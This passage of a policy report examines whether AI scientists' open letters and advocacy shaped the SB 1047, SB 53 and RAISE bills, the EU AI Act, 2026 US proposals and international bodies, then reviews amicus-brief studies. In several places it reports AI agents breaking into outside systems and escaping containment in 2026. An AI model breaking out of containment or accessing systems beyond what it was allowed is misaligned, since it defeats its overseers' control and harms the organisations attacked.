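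Companies and their allies lobbied hard against the RAISE Act. A coalition letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, had objected in particular to annual independent audits, and NetChoice's *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act* warned of a growing patchwork of state rules. In December, parents asked Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the bill as the legislature had passed it. Some had lost children to what they described as the harms of chatbots and social media. Their letter, the Tech Oversight Project's *Parents Letter to Gov Hochul* (2025), accused some of the world's largest AI companies of an "aggressive lobbying campaign".

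New York's governor can negotiate changes to a bill before signing it, and the legislature enacts them afterwards. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that Hochul crossed out the entire text and replaced it with language almost identical to SB 53. Legislative leaders then won back some of what she had removed, according to City & State (2025), and she signed the bill on 19 December.

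The final version of New York's RAISE Act keeps the 72-hour deadline, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an oversight office. It drops the ban on releasing dangerous models and cuts the penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Like California's law, it doesn't require audits. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, the amendments also limit the law to companies with more than $500 million in revenue and delay it until January 2027.

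Hochul's stated reason was that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). She may have believed that, but the industry also liked the result. Tech:NYC, which represents technology companies, thanked her and welcomed the alignment with California in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025).

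Hinton and Bengio therefore got a law, but without the parts that went furthest beyond California's. Li affected RAISE without needing to take a position on it, because the text that Hochul borrowed drew on a report by Li's group. If Hochul needed political cover to sign RAISE, it probably came from Newsom. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, had predicted that Newsom's signature on SB 53 would provide it.

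### The EU AI Act

Europe had a similar dispute two years earlier. The AI Act, as the European Commission proposed it in 2021, mostly covered specific uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and barely addressed general-purpose models, which can serve many uses. ChatGPT drew attention to this gap, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for companies that build such models.

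Scientists also disagreed about the EU's AI Act. In April 2023, Timnit Gebru and more than fifty other experts and organisations published a brief arguing that the Act should cover general-purpose models. Bengio also favoured binding rules. In June, LeCun signed a letter, mostly from executives of large European companies, warning that the Parliament's version would damage Europe's competitiveness. Gebru and Bengio disagree about how much attention the risk of extinction from AI deserves, so their agreement here is more informative than another joint letter from Bengio and Hinton would have been.

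In November, the governments of France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the binding rules with codes of conduct. France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and both companies had lobbied against the rules. Negotiators compromised in December. All providers of general-purpose models must supply some documentation, with exceptions for open-source models. Providers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

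LeCun and three of Europe's most powerful politicians did not get the codes of conduct they preferred, but open-source developers won exceptions. The supporters got binding duties, which the Parliament had already voted for. Neither group of scientists is known to have caused a specific change on its own.

### Congress in 2026

No comparable federal law existed by December 2026, although Congress was paying much more attention. Hinton's private briefing for senators on 16 September lasted an hour, and The Next Web reported beforehand that no one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. Another speaker, Ajeya Cotra, had investigated the attack on Hugging Face, so the senators were due to hear about a specific recent incident as well as Hinton's general warnings. That makes it harder to isolate any effect he had.

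On the same day, 20 organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders with much more specific requests. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the other signatories asked for binding government-set safety standards, compulsory independent evaluations of advanced models, and freedom for states to go further than Congress. Hinton, Bengio and Russell did not sign, but the Future of Life Institute did, and its co-founder Max Tegmark was the third speaker at the briefing.

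By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals, which Transformer described that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast models become more capable.

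These proposals overlap with Hinton's requests for independent evaluators and for checks like those on medicines, which Schiff's approval system roughly resembles. But the 20 organisations had also requested independent evaluations, and comparing AI with medicines is an old idea that Bengio used when he defended SB 1047. Hinton was also addressing senators, and Trahan sits in the House. None of the three proposals is known to be linked to a request that only a scientist was making.

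### What five cases can show

The table uses the four levels of evidence from the start of the report: someone noticed the scientist (1), cited the scientist (2), adopted one of the scientist's specific requests (3), or would have decided differently without the scientist (4).

| Bill | Scientists for | Scientists against | Industry | Outcome | Level of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Hinton, Bengio, Russell | Li, LeCun, Ng | Mostly against | Vetoed | Hinton and Bengio: 2, but only from the sponsor. Li: 1 |
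| SB 53, California, 2025 | Russell. Li spoke favourably at the signing | No comparable opponent known | Anthropic for, trade groups against or seeking changes | Law, after cuts | Li's group: 3. Bengio: 2, through his scientific report |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Hinton, Bengio | No comparable opponent known | Mostly against, until the rewrite | Law, after a rewrite | Hinton and Bengio: none from the governor. Li's group: 3, indirectly |
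| EU AI Act, general-purpose models, 2023 | Gebru, Bengio | LeCun | Mostly against | Law, after a compromise | No higher than 1 |
| US federal proposals, 2026 | Hinton, for independent evaluation in general | No comparable opponent known | OpenAI wants industry-wide rules | None enacted | Hinton: 1 |

Nothing reaches the fourth level, but five cases can still refute strong claims, because one counterexample is enough. SB 1047 did not become law despite support from Hinton, Bengio and Russell, and the EU adopted binding rules despite LeCun's opposition, so these scientists' positions don't guarantee the outcome. Support might still have improved a bill's chances, but five cases are too few to measure that.

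The main difficulty in comparing the bills is that several possible causes changed at once. Between SB 1047 and SB 53, the bill became weaker, Anthropic backed it, Li's group published its report and the evidence of risk grew. Four possible causes, each present or absent, make 16 combinations, and five cases can cover at most five of them. The cases also aren't independent, since New York copied California.

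Industry lobbying is the best documented of the rival explanations because of the committee's list of changes. It better explains what lawmakers cut than whether they acted at all, since the trade groups opposing SB 53 failed to get it vetoed.

The strength of the bills explains the pattern in the two states just as well. Both governors accepted publication and reporting duties, but neither accepted compulsory audits or a ban on releasing dangerous models. If strength is the explanation, famous supporters matter little, because a modest bill can pass without any and an ambitious bill fails despite several. But when legislators weaken a bill to satisfy lobbyists, its strength is partly a result of lobbying. The EU also doesn't fit this explanation, because its law is stricter than either state's and covers more models.

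Visible incidents best explain the timing of the federal proposals. Hinton, Bengio and Russell had asked for binding rules since at least 2024, but the strongest proposals in Congress came after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026. The 20 organisations cited that "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" as a reason to act. California and New York passed their laws before the break-ins, so lawmakers don't need such an incident to require transparency, though they may need one before they consider giving a government the power to stop a release.

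## What followed the major open letters

AI scientists have signed many more open letters than legislators have passed laws on frontier AI. The table compares six of the best-known letters. It leaves out "Not For Private Gain", the 2025 letter about OpenAI's restructuring.

| Letter | Main request | Organisers and signatories | Who cited it | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition, March 2019 | Amazon should stop selling its software to police | AI researchers, including Bengio and Gebru | Amazon's 2020 announcement does not mention it | Met in June 2020 |
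| Pause, March 2023 | All laboratories should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months | Future of Life Institute. Over 30,000 people, including Bengio, Russell and Musk | Members of the European Parliament, US senators | Not met |
| Extinction, May 2023 | Governments should make the risk a global priority | Center for AI Safety. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the heads of leading AI companies | The UK prime minister, the president of the European Commission | Too vague to judge |
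| Superintelligence, October 2025 | Governments should prohibit its development for now | Future of Life Institute. Over 50,000 people, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell | No official decision has publicly credited it | Not met |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | The US should back an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development | Over 1,300 AI company employees | Florida's attorney general, in his motion against OpenAI | No public sign of it |
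| Containment, October 2026 | An international body should set standards and record failures | 420 scientists, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell | No official decision has publicly credited it | Not yet met |

People remember these six because they attracted attention, so they probably make letters look more effective than they usually are.

### Amazon and face recognition

In January 2019 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini published an audit of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Amazon's product, Rekognition, misidentified the gender of 31 percent of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. Amazon objected that guessing gender is a different task from matching a face to a police database. In an open letter that March, a group of AI researchers answered Amazon's criticisms and asked the company to stop selling Rekognition to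 police. The dispute was about how to test a machine learning system, a subject within the signatories' own field.

Amazon kept selling Rekognition, its facial recognition software, to police. On 10 June 2020, about two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, the company announced that it would bar police from using the software for one year. In the announcement, Amazon said it hoped to give Congress time to write rules and did not mention researchers. It extended the ban indefinitely in 2021.

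Two days before Amazon's announcement, IBM had said it was giving up general-purpose face recognition, and Microsoft announced its own limits on police sales the day after. The protests over Floyd's death can explain why all three companies acted in the same week, but the researchers' letter can't, because they had written only to Amazon.

The protests explain less well why the companies gave up face recognition in particular. Researchers had been publishing audits of it since 2018, and the American Civil Liberties Union had campaigned against it for as long, showing that Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. By 2020 it was an obvious product for a technology company to give up. The letter contributed to that, but probably less than the audit it defended.

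### The six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter on 22 March 2023. The signatories asked for a pause by every major developer that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose one if the companies refused. Because they specified a length and a threshold for the pause, anyone can check whether it happened.

No laboratory paused in response. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its next large model. Musk incorporated his own AI company, xAI, the same month he signed the letter, and it released its first model in November.

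OpenAI made no concession by holding off on GPT-5, even though this was in line with the letter, because it hadn't scheduled the training. On 16 May Altman told a US Senate hearing, where the pause came up, that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. He had already said in April that the company wouldn't train it for some time, while complaining that the letter lacked technical detail. OpenAI had also kept developing products based on GPT-4.

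European legislators were more receptive to the letter. On 17 April, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act published a reply. They shared some of the signatories' concerns, rejected some of the more alarmist statements, and promised rules for very powerful AI. They also asked US President Joe Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, to convene a global summit.

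This is good evidence that the law's drafters had read the letter and found it useful, but weaker evidence that the letter changed the law, because the Parliament's two lead negotiators had already circulated draft duties for general-purpose models by mid-March, about a week before the letter appeared.

### The path to the UK summit

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence statement on extinction on 30 May 2023. *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* explains that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the organisers hoped a short text would help. The organisers didn't ask for a specific law or institution.

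Eight days later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that the UK would host the first global summit on AI safety. The wider sequence makes the statement look less decisive:

- 13 March: the UK government announces a taskforce on foundation models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT
- 22 March: the Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter
- 24 April: the government gives the taskforce £100 million
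- 1 May: Hinton's departure from Google becomes public
- 24 May: Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and his office says they discussed "existential threats"
- 30 May: the Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement
- 7 June: Sunak announces the summit
- 26 October: Sunak announces the AI Safety Institute
- 1 November: the summit opens at Bletchley Park

Sunak's office was therefore already referring to existential risk six days before the statement. Eight days is also a short time to come up with the idea of a summit and get American support for it, so officials had probably discussed it earlier. When the government announced the summit, it cited Sunak's talks with other G7 leaders and with the three company heads.

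The AI Safety Institute grew out of the taskforce, which the government had announced before either letter. At first ministers talked mostly about helping Britain build and adopt such models. The taskforce shifted its focus to dangerous capabilities that summer under Ian Hogarth, an investor who had published an essay in April against the race to build "God-like AI". The letters may have contributed to that shift, but so may Hogarth, Hinton and the executives.

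The best evidence of the statement's influence is what Sunak said about it. Soon after its publication, he said publicly that the government was looking "very carefully" at the warning. In his October speech announcing the institute, he quoted the statement in full and described its signatories as leading experts. He then said that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk, that some experts thought it would never materialise, and that Britain would not rush to regulate.

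So he used the scientists' words to justify research and diplomacy but declined to make the binding rules that many of them wanted. That fits the political cover theory at least as well as the persuasion theory. A government memo proposing the summit before 30 May would show that the idea didn't come from the statement, while a memo that first raised the idea in response to the statement would be strong evidence that it did.

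Von der Leyen quoted the same sentence in September 2023 when she proposed an international panel on AI, modelled on the one for climate change. The sentence must have been easier to quote than a full open letter because it was so short.

Biden issued an executive order on AI two days before the summit, and on the day it opened, Vice President Kamala Harris announced in London that the US would create a safety institute. American officials gave varied accounts of what had worried them. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had found plenty more to worry about in the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, whose villain is a rogue AI. Reed's remark doesn't show that the film shaped American AI policy, and officials' mentions of scientists' letters deserve the same caution.

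At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm. The summit also led to the international scientific report that Bengio chaired and that Li's group later used in California. The extinction statement may have led to the summit, the summit to Bengio's report, and the report to SB 53, but each of these links is uncertain. If each independently had a 50% chance of being real, the chance that all three were real would be one in eight. Bengio's influence on California is easier to trace to the report than to anything he signed.

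Hinton, Bengio and others argued in the journal *Science* that governments had still not done enough. The University of Oxford (2024) publicised their article, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, just before a second summit, in Seoul.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further, publishing a statement that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported developing it. The supporters CyberScoop listed ranged from Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety reported more than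 50,000 signatories.

No government has announced such a prohibition, perhaps partly because the text was so short. The organisers didn't say who would judge whether scientists agreed, how much public support would be enough, or how an inspector would recognise a project heading for superintelligence. Leaving these questions open may have made it easier for Bannon and Rice to sign, but legislators would have to answer them to draft a bill.

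The proposal in Congress closest to the statement is the SAFE AI Act, the discussion draft that would let the government limit how fast models become more capable. It appeared about a year after the statement and after the summer of hacking incidents. There is no public sign that its drafters relied on the statement.

### Employees, incidents and executives in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" it. They did not say that anyone should slow down yet.

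The open letter from frontier lab employees had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the Future of Life Institute later counted more than 1,300. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, called it the most important open letter in years, partly because so many people at these companies were willing to sign.

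That willingness is informative because employees of an AI company have an obvious reason to want fast development. But OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so signing probably carried little professional risk. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman told reporters the day after the letter's publication that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, and that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials. OpenAI was therefore lobbying for a similar policy through at least two channels, the letter and the talks with officials, and either could have led to a change in White House policy.

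The hacking incidents make it even harder to isolate the letter's effect. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models two days after the letter. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* covered both the escapes and the letter. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress then demanded urgent action to understand what had happened and prevent a repeat. Their demand was about the incidents, which are enough to explain it without the letter.

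In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. Amodei had signed the employees' letter and Altman's company had helped to write it, so this does not count as a response to the letter by independent decision makers.

OpenAI's pause in training that month came three and a half years after the Future of Life Institute asked for one, but it is poor evidence that the open letters persuaded the company. OpenAI stopped only its own training, and the incidents had just shown that it needed better safeguards. Axios also notes that the employees acknowledged that no single laboratory could realistically slow down alone, which is roughly what OpenAI did.

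OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all had employees among the signatories, and all four disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. Comparing them therefore can't show whether the two are related. That would take a company with signatories but no such disclosure, or with a disclosure but no signatories.

The employees' actual request, for an international effort, has had less success. In September six companies signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures, which had no formal means of enforcement, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The accord was only between American companies and their own government. In November Amodei published a more detailed plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which includes outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger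 model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause.

### The October letter and the order of events

*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), published on 13 October, asked organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks to isolate them properly, and at first to keep them off the internet altogether. It asked governments and experts to establish an international body to standardise safer ways of giving models more access. It also called for developers to be required to report containment failures to that body, which would eventually make them public.

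Many of the 420 signatories work on computer security, including Dan Boneh, a cryptographer at Stanford. EFE's *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo* (2026) named Russell alongside Hinton and Bengio. The letter left open whether the summer's incidents showed that AI systems don't reliably do what their makers intend or were an irresponsible lapse in ordinary security, so a security researcher who thought talk of extinction was nonsense could sign it. LeCun did not sign, although Reuters reports that he also attributes the incidents mainly to engineering failures.

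Judging only by what happened after its publication, the letter would seem to have had a remarkable effect. On 28 October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary scheme for countries to share reports of AI failures and near misses (EconoTimes, *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports*, 2026). In November Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged other governments to share lessons from AI incidents (EconoTimes, *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks*, 2026). A week later the head of the United Nations urged countries to establish AI safety safeguards within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

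But the idea was already circulating in September. In the middle of the month, Carney said it would make sense to have a global "technology stability" body similar to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. On 22 September his AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had discussed the idea with his G7 counterparts (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). The same day, the Dutch government published a call from the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission for compulsory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). By the end of the month, Solomon's proposal included incident reporting.

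All of this happened before the letter. Reuters reports that two days before the letter was published, the Trump administration also stopped blocking American laboratories from giving early access to their models to Britain's AI Security Institute, as the institute from 2023 is now called. If the letter had been published a week earlier, this decision would look like a response to it.

Some signatories may have influenced the Canadian proposal in ways other than the letter. The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) reports that Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis lead research at the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and that Gillian Hadfield had just joined Carney's advisory council on AI. If any of them suggested the board to Solomon, a scientist influenced him privately, without needing the letter. Their emails or the council's minutes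 could show whether this happened.

The letter could still affect what such a body does. Solomon described a board that would evaluate models before their release, and Wong proposed voluntary reporting. The scientists wanted compulsory reports that eventually become public, and common standards for containment. If governments create a body with the two features the scientists wanted, and attribute them to the letter in their drafts, that would be much better evidence of the letter's influence than the creation of the body itself.

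No global tech stability board has been created yet. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) said on 30 November that companies still decide how, when and what to report when a model breaks out. On 3 December, Solomon was still saying that the board needed to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

### Do the letters help large companies?

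In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle named a common political alliance "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists want to ban Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers want the ban because they sell more when the shops are shut. In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm funds AI start-ups, cast worried AI scientists as the Baptists and chief executives who would gain from regulation as the bootleggers. On this view Hinton can be sincere and still serve Google's interests, so his reply to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely doesn't refute the objection.

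The gain would come from costs that don't grow with a company's size. A compulsory $5 million audit would take 0.01% of revenue at a company that brings in $50 billion, but 50% at a start-up that brings in $10 million. Altman gave the theory some support in May 2023, when he asked senators to create an agency that would license the most capable models, two weeks before he signed the extinction statement.

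What followed the letters doesn't fit well with the theory that the largest AI companies were using scientists to build a barrier against small competitors. OpenAI lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act and opposed SB 1047. The laws in California and New York apply mainly to large companies, so start-ups escape most of the costs.

A stronger version of the objection is that companies may like warnings that make their products sound powerful and commit them to nothing. The web page *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* compares the signatories of three letters. The heads of the major AI companies signed the extinction statement, which asked for no restrictions. Musk was the only company leader to sign the pause letter, and by October 2025 none had signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. An executive's signature on the extinction statement is therefore weak evidence that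 he would accept limits on his own company. The objection doesn't apply to scientists who signed both of the letters that proposed restrictions.

The pause letter called for a six-month stop on training anything more powerful than GPT-4, which would also have hurt OpenAI, the market leader, by giving its competitors time to catch up. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, was about to become one of those competitors.

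*Pacing the Frontier* is the hardest of the six to defend against this objection. Leading AI companies helped to write or endorse it, and an enforced slowdown could stop competitors from overtaking them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". But that plan would also put evaluators inside the largest laboratories and let the government block their riskiest training, which suggests that the aim is not only to hold back smaller rivals. Who gains would depend on the details, since rules that applied only above a high level of capability would burden the leaders most, while a general licence for training AI would favour companies that could afford the legal fees.

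The October 2026 letter came from academics and asked the companies to disclose embarrassing failures. But it also asked them to keep every model capable of cyberattacks offline, which could have a side effect that LeCun has long warned about. Keeping these models offline would in practice prevent their open release, because a company can disconnect a model on its own servers from the internet but can't control copies that others have downloaded. Closed companies would also lose business, since they couldn't sell these models as internet-connected agents, but only open developers would have to abandon their way of releasing models.

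### Do they distract from present harms?

Gebru and Bender complained that the pause letter drew attention away from present harms. Their complaint is partly a prediction about politics, and it should be most accurate where attention is scarcest, such as at the UK summit, which lasted two days and concentrated on frontier models. Beforehand, more than 100 trade unions, charities and other groups wrote to Sunak that the summit was a missed opportunity and marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. In London that week, Harris asked whether it was not existential for an elderly man to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm.

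Governments can address present harms and extreme risks at the same time. Biden's executive order dealt with discrimination and workers' rights as well as dangerous models. The EU kept its rules on specific uses of AI when it added duties for general-purpose models. In 2025 Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots two weeks after SB 53, which covers catastrophic risks. Officials might still have done more about present harms without the warnings of extinction, but these examples count against the strongest version of the complaint, that such warnings displace action on present harms.

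Researchers who care about present harms can also use open letters, as Gebru did when she signed the 2019 letter to Amazon. In 2023 she objected to the subject and framing. That objection applies less to the October 2026 letter, whose signatories were responding to break-ins that had already happened. Even so, a registry of containment failures would not help the underpaid data workers and misidentified suspects whom she wanted officials to think about first.

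## Statistical studies and field experiments on courts and legislators

Researchers can use data on thousands of court decisions to compare cases that attracted outside support with similar cases that didn't, which no single case study can do. They can make a better comparison among legislators by randomly choosing which ones receive a message.

### Strong cases may attract more briefs

Most of the research on courts concerns amicus briefs at the US Supreme Court. Checking whether the side with more briefs wins more often is an obvious method that can be badly misleading.

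Suppose briefs have no effect. In this invented example, a court hears 50 parties with strong cases, who win 80 percent of the time, and 50 with weak cases, who win 40 percent of the time. Outside groups prefer to support parties who are likely to win, so they file briefs for 40 of the strong parties and 10 of the weak ones. Parties with briefs then win 72 percent of the time and parties without them 48 percent. A researcher who ignored the strength of the cases would wrongly conclude that briefs raise the win rate by 24 percentage points. If groups instead filed mostly for parties who were likely to lose, the same comparison could make briefs look less helpful than they are.

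*The Amicus Machine* (Larsen and Devins, 2016) describes specialist Supreme Court lawyers who "wrangle" the right supporters for a case and "whisper" to them to coordinate the message. A party with many supporting briefs may therefore just have hired a very good lawyer, who might have won without them.

### Half a century of Supreme Court decisions

Kearney and Merrill (2000), in *The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on the Supreme Court*, examined all 6,141 cases the Court decided after oral argument from its 1946 term to its 1995 term. When nobody filed an amicus brief, the petitioner (the side asking the Court to overturn a lower court's decision) won 60 percent of the time. The petitioner's win rate was less than one point higher when briefs supported the petitioner, and about 7 points lower when they supported the respondent, who defends the lower court's decision. Kearney and Merrill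 suspect that respondents gain more because they tend to have less experienced lawyers.

They then looked at cases where all the briefs were on one side.

| Briefs on one side, with none on the other | Change in petitioner's win rate if they support the petitioner | Change if they support the respondent |
|---|---|---|
| One | Up 7 points | Down 4 points |
| Two | Up 11 points | Down 10 points |
| Three or more | Down 1 point | Down 4 points |

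If justices simply followed the weight of organised opinion, three or more unopposed briefs should have helped most. Kearney and Merrill wanted to study extreme cases like *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), in which 14 briefs, most of them from organisations of therapists and social workers, supported a legal privilege for psychotherapists and none opposed it. They found no other case in fifty years with so many briefs on one side and none on the other.

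Much of the apparent effect may come from a few regular filers. Kearney and Merrill added four of them to their statistical model: the federal government, the states, the American Civil Liberties Union and the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions. When they also removed those filers' briefs from the counts, an advantage of one or two briefs was no longer statistically significant. Other groups' briefs may have had no effect, or too few cases may have remained to detect one. The model adjusts for who filed but not for the strength of each side's legal argument.

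In *Friends of the Court*, the political scientist Collins (2004) controlled for more differences between cases: the Court's ideology, each side's resources, the federal government's position and how the case had reached the Court. Using 4,836 cases from 1953 to 1985, he estimated that a typical petitioner had a 71.8 percent chance of winning with no amicus briefs on either side. One supporting brief raised it to 73.6 percent and three raised it to 77.1 percent, while three briefs for the respondent lowered it to 64.6 percent.

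Collins also tested whether groups tend to file briefs for the side that is already likely to win. He took the briefs out of his model, used it to predict the winner of each case, and counted the briefs on each side. Predicted winners had an average of 0.619 briefs and predicted losers 0.615, which suggests that groups don't favor likely winners. But the test depends on accurate predictions, and even with the briefs included, the model predicted 67 percent of cases correctly, compared with 65 percent for always choosing the petitioner. Lawyers who have read both sides' arguments can probably predict better than that, so they may still have favored likely winners in a way that Collins's test couldn't detect.

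His estimate of about two points per brief is the best available for this period. An effect of that size would change the outcome only in close cases, as the information theory predicts.

### Whose name is on the brief

Open letters depend on long lists of names, but Collins found that once he controlled for the number of briefs, the number of organisations that signed them had no detectable effect on judges' decisions. He counted only organisations, so his results don't show whether a brief from a hundred professors does better than a brief from one.

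Famous scientists sometimes get a justice's attention. In *Webster v. Reproductive Health Services*, a 1989 abortion case that Collins discusses, Justice Harry Blackmun cited the brief of "167 Distinguished Scientists and Physicians, including 11 Nobel Laureates". But Blackmun was dissenting on the main questions, and the side the laureates supported lost.

Kearney and Merrill checked whether, in general, sides win more often when the Court cites a brief supporting them. In 427 cases, the Court's main opinion cited exactly one amicus brief and ruled either for or against the side it supported. Sides with a cited brief did about as well as sides with ordinary briefs. Justices may cite a brief in order to reject it, and Kearney and Merrill point out that clerks may search the briefs for useful material only after the justices have voted. A citation by a justice or a governor is therefore poor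 evidence that a brief affected the result.

The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government at the Supreme Court, did far better than other filers. The petitioner's win rate was 17 points above the benchmark in the 578 cases where the Solicitor General supported the petitioner, and 26 points below it in the 296 cases where the Solicitor General supported the respondent. Kearney and Merrill attribute this partly to the office's reputation for stating the law accurately. If they are right, this is an example of a trusted source persuading judges. But the Solicitor General also speaks for the executive branch, which the Court relies on to carry out its rulings, and no scientist has that advantage.

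Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Hitt (2013), in *Quality Over Quantity*, tested whether prominence matters among filers in general. For each decade, they mapped which organisations had signed briefs together. They scored each organisation by how many others it had signed with, giving more weight to those that were well connected themselves. They then compared the highest score on each side of a case with the justices' votes between 1946 and 2001.

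When the liberal side had at least three more briefs than the conservative side, standing made no detectable difference. In the remaining cases, most of which had similar numbers of briefs on both sides, it had a small effect. A large increase in the top conservative group's standing (two standard deviations) lowered the chance of a liberal vote by about 3 percentage points, and the same increase for the top liberal group raised it by about 1 point.

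That 1-point average combines opposite reactions. As the top liberal group's standing rose from the lowest value to the highest, a fairly liberal justice's chance of voting for the liberal side rose from 74 to 83 percent, but a fairly conservative justice's fell from 46 to 39 percent. Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues think some justices use a prominent name as a sign of which side to oppose. If officials come to associate Hinton with one political camp, his support could lose votes in the other.

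The study has the same weakness as the others, since well-connected groups may choose their cases carefully. It adjusts for the justices' ideology, the litigants' resources, the lower court's decision and the Solicitor General's position, but not for the merits of the cases. Its measure of standing also differs greatly from scientific reputation, as the top organisations were railroads in the 1930s and farmers' and ranchers' associations in the 2000s.

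Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues cite a survey of 70 former Supreme Court clerks that bears more directly on scientists. Clerks screen briefs for the justices, and 88 percent said they would give closer attention, at least at first, to a brief from a prominent academic. A famous name may therefore get clerks to read a brief, but that is far from changing a justice's vote.

### Facts that nobody has tested

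Supreme Court justices are less strict than trial judges about factual claims in amicus briefs. *The Trouble with Amicus Facts* (Larsen, 2014) examined cases in which a justice relied on an amicus brief for a statement of fact. It found that justices cite the brief as the authority, rather than the brief's source, and that the opposing party often fails to check the claim. Larsen recalled in a later memo that about one in five of the citations to amicus briefs in the study were for facts. *Dodgy Data From Amicus Briefs Influencing The Supreme Court* (Today's General Counsel, 2014) puts the number of these factual citations at 124 between 2008 and 2013. Some of the briefs it describes relied on blog posts, emails or research that the group filing the brief had paid for.

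Scholars may benefit from this habit more than most. Legalytics' *The Rise of Scholars Amicus Briefs* describes justices turning to academics for empirical claims, history and legal analysis. A scientist's estimate of the risk from AI could therefore have more influence in a Supreme Court brief than it had in Russell's testimony, where the judge wanted to know whose numbers he was using. That should worry people on both sides of the AI debate, because nobody would have cross-examined the scientist.

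There is also evidence that new information in briefs has little effect. According to Collins, more than 65 percent of the briefs filed in the Court's 1992 term contained information that the parties' own briefs lacked. But Spriggs and Wahlbeck (1997), in *Amicus curiae and the role of information at the Supreme Court*, found that majority opinions were much less likely to adopt arguments from briefs that offered only new ones. The parties may have left those arguments out because they were weak. Still, the finding seems to conflict with the view, held by Collins and by Kearney and Merrill, that briefs work mainly by informing the justices. The results can be reconciled if briefs help most by improving a party's existing argument. In that case, a scientist would help most by explaining a point that the lawyers have already raised.

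### Newer cases and other courts

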